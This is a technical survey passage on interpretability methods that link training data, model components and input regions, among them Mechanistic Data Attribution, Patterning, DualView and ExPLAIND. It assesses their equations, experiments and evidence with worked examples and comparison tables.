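Let $K_D$, $K_C$ and $K_X$ be the training examples, components and pieces of the input that we keep. The joint counterfactual output $F(K_D,K_C,K_X)$ is the number we get by training a model on $K_D$, ablating every component outside $K_C$, and running the ablated model on $K_X$. If we keep everything of two kinds and vary only the third, $F$ becomes one of the separate set functions for data, components or inputs.

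In an invented example, a classifier has a margin of 4.0 on a test image. The table gives the margin after removing one training example, one component, or both, with the full image as input in each case.

| | Component kept | Component ablated | Effect of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the training data | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Example left out | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Effect of the example | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

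The example adds 1.5 to the margin with the component in place and only 0.1 without it, so most of its effect depends on that component. The interaction, shown in the bottom right corner, is $4.0-2.5-1.0+0.9=1.4$. Adding the separate attributions, 1.5 for the example and 3.0 for the component, leaves out this interaction and predicts a margin of −0.5 with both removed, but the actual margin is 0.9.

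If ablating a component removes a training example's effect, training on that example may have built the component. But the example might instead have shaped a later component that takes this one's output as input. Or the component might be an early filter that the whole network depends on, in which case ablating it would remove the effect of almost any training example. Repeating the measurement with other examples and other components would help tell these explanations apart.

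One can reuse each retrained network for any number of ablations and deletions, so measuring all eight outputs for one unit of each kind requires training only two networks. The number of possible interactions is a bigger obstacle. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, 50,000 training photographs and 2,306 filters form 115 million pairs, so one would have to work with groups of photographs and a short list of filters.

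### The same component in a different network

A more basic problem with the bottom row of the table is that it requires ablating "the same" component in a network that was trained differently. If the two networks started from different random parameters, filter 17 in one does not correspond to filter 17 in the other. One can even reorder the filters in a layer, and adjust the next layer to match, without changing any output.

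Fixing the seed, as in the single-model setting, gives both networks the same starting point. This makes components more likely to keep the same roles but doesn't guarantee it. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) changed the training data of small language models and tracked their induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is A, an induction head raises the probability of B. In a model with 14 million parameters, the change in data shifted each head's induction score by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In a model with 160 million, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, possibly taking over its function.

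A handover like this would distort the results in the invented case. Suppose that after retraining without the training example, another component takes over the original component's function. Ablating the original component then leaves the margin near 2.5, and its effect falls from 3.0 to zero. The component would appear to depend entirely on the training example, when its function had only moved.

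One remedy is to identify components by what they do, for instance by ablating whichever heads have the highest induction scores in each retrained model. Another is to consider only changes so small that components keep their roles. Most existing work takes the second approach, using derivatives around a trained model.

### Tracing an attention head to its training text

Chen and colleagues start from the influence function and make two changes. The output function $f$ now measures how well a chosen head does its job, and the derivatives cover only that head's parameters $h$. The score of a training sequence $z$ is

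$$w_z=-\nabla_h f^{\top}H_h^{-1}\nabla_h \ell_z ,$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on the sequence and $H_h$ is an EK-FAC approximation to the Hessian for the head's parameters. A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight should strengthen the head. For an induction head, $f$ is the amount the head adds directly to the logits of the correct continuations in random repeated sequences. For a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, $f$ is the average attention it pays to that token.

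Restricting the derivatives to one head greatly reduces the computation, but the score then leaves out indirect effects. For example, an induction head typically relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so text that strengthens the earlier head also helps the induction head.

They tested the scores on Pythia, a family of open language models whose training data and data order are public. They trained the four smallest sizes, from 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored every sequence in the part of training when the head forms. For the induction head of the smallest model, they scored about a million sequences and selected the top 100,000. They then repeated the training with the selected sequences either blocked from updating the model or duplicated. As a control, they did the same with the same number of random sequences.

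Blocking the selected sequences delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Blocking or duplicating random sequences had little effect. This held for all four sizes and both types of head, which is good evidence that the scores identify text that matters for the head.

The selected text is highly repetitive: XML files, program code, LaTeX, and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". To test whether a simple count of repetitions would have worked as well, Chen and colleagues built a stricter control with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences as the selected text and a similar entropy and mix of domains. Their selection had a larger effect than this control. It also did better than a selection based only on where the head attends, ignoring what it writes to the output.

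The selected sequences affect how soon the head forms, but probably not whether it forms. With or without them, the models eventually reached similar induction scores, and the head kept developing even when 95% of the sequences in a window were blocked. The training data is highly redundant for this mechanism, in the sense used earlier for duplicates, so the head doesn't depend on any particular sequences.

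One of their additional checks comes close to the invented example. They took 14-million-parameter models trained with the selected text unchanged, blocked or duplicated, set the induction head's output to zero in each, and measured how far the logit of the correct token fell on a copying task. The training conditions ranked in the same order by this drop as by the head's induction score. The check covers all four cells of the table, but for a group of sequences instead of a single example, and it uses the model size in which the heads kept their roles. It shows that how much the head contributes depends on the training data, but they didn't predict the size of the interaction.

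They also turned the findings into new training data. A language model extracted about 900 patterns from the 2,000 top-scored sequences of the smallest model, then wrote programs to generate text with those patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the window from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. Patterns extracted from the largest model's top sequences raised its score only to 0.521. If this holds up, researchers can do the attribution on a small model and apply the result to a larger one, even though the individual heads don't correspond between models.

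The work's title refers to "interpretable units" in general, and its method is also defined for single neurons and learned features, but only the heads have been tested by retraining. For the features, and for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the evidence is that the top-scored text looks plausible.

### Starting from the change one wants

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reverse the question and ask which data would produce a given change in the components. They use a quantity called susceptibility, which *Structural Inference* (2025) defines for parts of a network. For a single head, the definition involves varying the head's weights at random near their trained values, mostly where the loss is low, while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The average rise in loss shows how much the head's weights can change without much effect on the loss. The head's susceptibility to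 a training token is the rate at which this average changes when the token is given slightly more weight in the training data.

A covariance over the wandering weights gives this rate, so one can estimate it without retraining. With one row per component and one column per token, the susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$, and a small change $dh$ in the weights of the tokens changes the components' averages by

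$$d\mu=\chi\,dh .$$

If some reweighting can produce a desired change $d\mu^*$, the smallest one that does so is $dh=\chi^{+}d\mu^*$, where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$.

Each entry of the matrix $\chi$ describes how one component responds to one piece of data, so the matrix describes data and components jointly. Wang and Murfet tested it by retraining models. In a language model with 3 million parameters, giving more weight to the tokens the method selected made the induction heads form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented this. In a second task, a transformer classified strings of brackets, and two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One rule requires the brackets to nest properly, while the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Reweighting the data changed the proportion of retrained models that learned each rule.

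These experiments test the direction of the change. It is less clear whether a susceptibility also predicts the size of the change after retraining, because susceptibilities come from sampling around the current parameters rather than from continued training, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) has since applied the method to reward models, which score the answers of other models. It turns a score for every training pair into a weight for retraining.

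### When no single component is responsible

Both methods need a component worth studying. No well-understood attention head explains why models refuse harmful requests, so Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace the training data to a simple model of the behavior instead. They ran prompts through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept the 75 features, out of 12,288, whose average activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts.

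If $X$ holds these features for every prompt and $Y$ the log-probability that the model begins with "I can't", ridge regression gives the coefficients

$$W=U^{-1}X^{\top}Y,\qquad U=X^{\top}X+\lambda I .$$

The next step is to train the language model for one gradient step on a single fine-tuning pair, a prompt with its desired response. The step changes $X$ and $Y$ slightly. Since $UW=X^{\top}Y$ must hold before and after, the coefficients change by approximately

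$$\Delta W\approx U^{-1}\big[\Delta X^{\top}(Y-XW)+X^{\top}(\Delta Y-\Delta X\,W)\big].$$

The formula separates a pair's effect on how the model represents the prompts ($\Delta X$) from its effect on how readily the model refuses given the same representation ($\Delta Y$).

Habibi and colleagues did this for 200 pairs, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. Many pairs affected features that had little to do with their content. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog pushed the feature for violent scenes towards refusal, which is desirable, but it also pushed a feature for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups the same way.

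The weak point is the regression. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted whether the language model would refuse with 69.6% accuracy, when always guessing the more common outcome would get 68.0%. It did better on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% accuracy against a 50% baseline. The regression was also fitted to natural variation in the features between prompts, and nobody ablated the features to test their effects. In one fit, the feature with the largest positive coefficient is negatively correlated with refusal, which Habibi and colleagues explain as a correction for other terms in the regression. A score that traces a training pair to such a coefficient is weak evidence of what the language model would do without the feature.

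They also used the scores to remove pairs that mainly affected the wrong features, then fine-tuned again. Another language model judged the responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Share of refusals that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| all 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| pairs removed by a numerical rule | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
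| pairs removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

The gain of 4.5 percentage points in the last row is nine prompts, and it required a person to read the flagged pairs. The automatic rule gained one prompt. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control with randomly removed pairs, ran each condition once, and used overlapping prompts for selection and evaluation. Fine-tuning on all 200 pairs made the model refuse too much, so removing almost any set of refusal pairs might have helped.

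### Which part of a training image matters?

When data is combined with inputs, the pieces may belong to the test image, as in the joint function above, or to the training image. The second case is data attribution with smaller units, such as a patch of a photograph instead of the whole photograph.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) combine data and input attribution. They first score a training image by the cosine similarity between the parameter gradients of its loss and of the test image's loss. If the gradients point the same way, a training step on one image should also reduce the loss on the other. They then treat this score as the output to explain and differentiate it with respect to each pixel of the training image. The result is a map of the regions that make the training image helpful or harmful for that test image.

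The same training image can therefore have different maps for different test images. If a training image shows a person and a dog, the map highlights the person when the test image is labelled "person" and the dog when the test image is labelled "dog".

The case for such maps is strongest when the cause of an error is absent from the test image. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the corner of training images with sheep. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often misclassified sheep without one as cows. Grad-CAM, a standard input attribution method, highlighted the sheep in one of these test images, which did not explain the error because the image had no square to highlight. The most influential training images all had the square, and their maps highlighted it. When Bacha and George increased the share of marked images, the network's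 accuracy on sheep fell and the maps put more weight on the square.

For each of 50 CIFAR-10 test images, the 20 most helpful images were selected from a set that the network had not trained on. Only the top-scored pixels of each selected image were kept, the rest were filled with the dataset's average colour, and the network was trained for one more step on the result. The control kept the same number of random pixels. The table gives the average change in the loss on the test image, so lower is better.

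| Pixels kept | Random pixels | Top-scored pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

Top-scored pixels did better at every level, though at 70% the difference could be chance. The test does intervene on the data, but the intervention is much smaller than the one the paper's summary describes, which is masking training images and retraining. One extra training step on a new image shows what that image would add now, not how the network would have turned out if a region had been missing all along.

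The columns are also odd, because keeping 10% of random pixels lowered the loss while keeping 20% raised it by the same amount. Part of the effect is probably missingness bias, this time on the training side. Top-scored pixels may also lie closer together than random ones and leave more recognisable shapes, so random connected regions would be a fairer control. The intervals are likely too narrow, because the 1,000 pairs share only 50 test images.

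DualXDA covers both sides, the training image and the test image. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, presented its first version. They keep a trained network up to its last layer and replace that layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Its score for a class is a sum over training examples,

$$\sum_i c_i\, f(x_i)^{\top}f(x),$$

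where $f(x)$ is the list of activations that the network computes for image $x$ just before the last layer. Only examples on or near the boundary have a coefficient $c_i$ other than zero, so the list of influential examples is short. Each term depends on the two images through $f(x_i)$ and $f(x)$, and an ordinary input attribution method can trace it back to regions of both. One can then see which part of the test image the network matched with which part of the training image.

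Yolcu and colleagues tested the scores of whole training images on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They checked, for example, whether the top-scored image had the right class, and whether high scores exposed wrong labels and led to the 3% of training images with a planted mark. The method did about as well as its competitors with much less computation. However, they checked the maps that link the two images only by eye.

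The formula also holds the activations fixed. Deleting a training image and retraining would change every $f(x_i)$. Even with fixed activations, refitting the support vector machine without one of two identical images would give the other a larger coefficient and leave the prediction almost the same. The terms therefore describe how the fitted classifier computes its score, not the effects of removing images.

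### Dividing up one training run

ExPLAIND, a method by Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, combines training examples, components and training steps in a single formula. It starts from the fact that a model's output after training is its output before training plus the changes made at each step:

$$f_{\theta_N}(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)+\sum_{s=0}^{N-1}\big[f_{\theta_{s+1}}(x)-f_{\theta_s}(x)\big].$$

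Each bracket is the difference between two points in parameter space. As with Integrated Gradients, it equals the average derivative along the straight line between them, multiplied by the distance moved and summed over parameters:

$$f_{\theta_{s+1}}(x)-f_{\theta_s}(x)=\sum_i g_{s,i}(x)\,(\theta_{s+1,i}-\theta_{s,i}),\qquad g_{s,i}(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_i}\big(\theta_s+t(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)\big)\,dt .$$

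In plain gradient descent, the distance moved is itself a sum over the examples in the batch $B_s$, namely $-\alpha_s\sum_{k\in B_s}\partial\ell_k/\partial\theta_i$, where $\alpha_s$ is the step size. Substituting this gives

$$f_{\theta_N}(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)-\sum_s\sum_i\sum_{k\in B_s}\psi_{s,i,k}(x),\qquad \psi_{s,i,k}(x)=\alpha_s\,g_{s,i}(x)\,\frac{\partial\ell_k}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta_s).$$

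The tensor of influences, as Eichin and colleagues call it, contains one number for each combination of step, parameter and training example. Earlier work had derived such a formula for simple gradient descent, and they extend it to AdamW, the optimiser used to train most language models. AdamW carries each gradient into later steps with shrinking weight, so an example still contributes after its batch has passed. It also pulls all parameters towards zero, which adds a separate term that is not attributed to any example.

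Different sums over the array answer different questions.

| Sum over | What remains |
|---|---|
| steps and parameters | a score for each training example |
| steps and examples | a score for each parameter, which one can add up by head or layer |
| parameters and examples | a score for each training step |
| steps only | how much each example changed the output through each parameter |

Separate attributions can provide every row except the last. The full array is too large to store for any real model, so in practice one adds up the terms early, for example by summing the gradients of all examples before multiplying.

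The formula is an identity, so any error comes from approximating the integral. With 100 points per step, the sums reproduced every classification by an image network, a digit classifier and a small transformer for modular addition. With 10 points, agreement dropped to 74.8% for the transformer but stayed above 99% for the other two. Because the terms must add up to the output however the model works, these checks confirm the arithmetic but don't test a prediction.

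### An exact share is not a removal effect

The one-parameter example from the discussion of derivatives through training shows the difference. A step on the first training example moved the parameter from 0 to 1, and a step on the second moved it to 2.5. ExPLAIND would give the two training examples shares of 1 and 1.5, which add up to exactly 2.5.

Dropping the first example's share leaves 1.5, but training without that example ends at 2, because the second step then starts from 0 and moves the parameter further. The share measures the first example's contribution in the actual run, without accounting for how later steps would change if it were absent. MAGIC's derivative includes that change, so it gives the first example 0.5 and correctly predicts the result of removing it.

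Eichin and colleagues tested how well the data scores predict retraining, though they say the scores are not designed for it. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with half of the data removed at random, all three methods tested predicted almost nothing. ExPLAIND's scores had an LDS of 0.06, and TracIn and a single-model version of TRAK each had 0.05. On MNIST, TRAK did best at every removal size except leave-one-out, where ExPLAIND came first. Eichin and colleagues attribute the poor result to the test, which describes an average training run, whereas their scores describe a specific one. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the toy example the share is wrong even with everything random held fixed.

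The scores did better on components. For the digit classifier, the researchers ranked all parameters outside the last layer by importance and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. With between 70% and 99% of the parameters removed, accuracy was similar to that of a well-known pruning method that retrains the network after each round. The pruned network's output probabilities were also closer to the original's, though there is no particular reason to expect retraining to preserve them. This test actually removes parameters, and its results support the ranking, but it doesn't compare the predicted outputs with the actual ones. There is reason to expect them to differ, because a parameter's share covers its movement from its random starting value, while pruning sets it to zero.

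### What the shares revealed about training

ExPLAIND has perhaps been most useful so far as a record of training that gives researchers ideas for experiments. Eichin and colleagues applied it to grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and much later, quite suddenly, starts to get new cases right. Their transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113. It had memorised the training set by about step 800, when it still failed almost every test case, and it reached 100% on the test set at step 1,939.

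The decoder, which turns the final activations into an answer, had the most influence during memorisation. The influence of the attention and middle layers peaked next. Late in training, the influence of the input embeddings kept rising slightly while that of the other layers fell. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the middle layers learned a general method first and the outer layers then adapted to it.

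They checked this by moving layers between models. New networks that started with the trained attention layer and first middle layer, and random values elsewhere, generalised within 200 steps and skipped memorisation. Transferring the attention layer alone had the same effect. Putting the final outer layers into half-trained networks raised their accuracy by more than 15%, while other combinations of layers lowered it. These experiments change components and training time together, so they are joint counterfactuals of a kind. The shares suggested which layers to move, but didn't predict how much accuracy would change.

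The second case study is EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers had 37 saved checkpoints but not the original sequence of training batches, so they put together one batch of similar text and took a single training step from each checkpoint. The shares reproduced the resulting changes in loss with an average error of less than 0.01% of the average change. Up to about step 60,000 of the original training, most of the improvement came from MLP layers. After that, attention layers and the middle of the network contributed more.

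The accuracy figure applies to the 37 simulated steps. That these steps represent the hundreds or thousands of real steps between checkpoints is a plausible assumption. Eichin and colleagues also summed over the training text here, so this study links components with training time but doesn't trace anything to particular examples.

### Which predictions have researchers tested?

The table lists what each method links and how its developers checked the link.

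| Method | What it links | Intervention | Control | Predicted size compared with the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Data Attribution | training text, attention heads | blocked or duplicated text and retrained | random text, matched text | no, direction only |
| Patterning | training tokens, components | reweighted tokens and retrained | opposite reweighting | no, direction only |
| Symbolic variant | fine-tuning pairs, internal features | removed pairs and retrained | none with random removal | no |
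| Training Feature Attribution | training images, their pixels | one extra step on masked images | random pixels | no, direction only |
| DualView | training images, regions of both images | none for the linked regions | none | no |
| ExPLAIND | examples, parameters, steps | retrained on random subsets; pruned parameters | other attribution methods | for data only, with an LDS of 0.06 |

Mechanistic Data Attribution has the best evidence, because it made a directional prediction that could have failed, tested it by retraining models of four sizes, and compared the result with two kinds of control. *Patterning* has similar evidence on smaller problems. Neither has been given the test that datamodels passed in 2022, which was to predict a number for the outcome of an unseen data removal and then carry out the removal. ExPLAIND is the only joint method whose paper tried a similar test, and its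 data scores failed.

None of these methods covers training examples, components and pieces of the test input together. ExPLAIND has three axes, but the third is the training step rather than the test input. DualView could in principle come closer, because each term $f(x_i)^{\top}f(x)$ is a sum over the activations in the last hidden layer, and one could split it into contributions that are each tied to a training image, a hidden unit and a region of the test image. These would still be shares of a fitted score, with the network frozen, and nobody seems to have tested them by removing the images, units or regions.

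Estimating the joint function directly looks feasible on CIFAR-10, since 1,000 training runs at 17 seconds each take less than five hours on one graphics processor. The networks would share their initial parameters and train on random combinations of, say, 20 groups of photographs. For each network, the researcher would first check on a fixed set of images that the filters still respond as they did in the original network, then ablate random groups of filters and mask random patches of the test image. Two surrogates, one with interactions between the three kinds of unit and one without, would then predict the margins for combinations not used to fit them.
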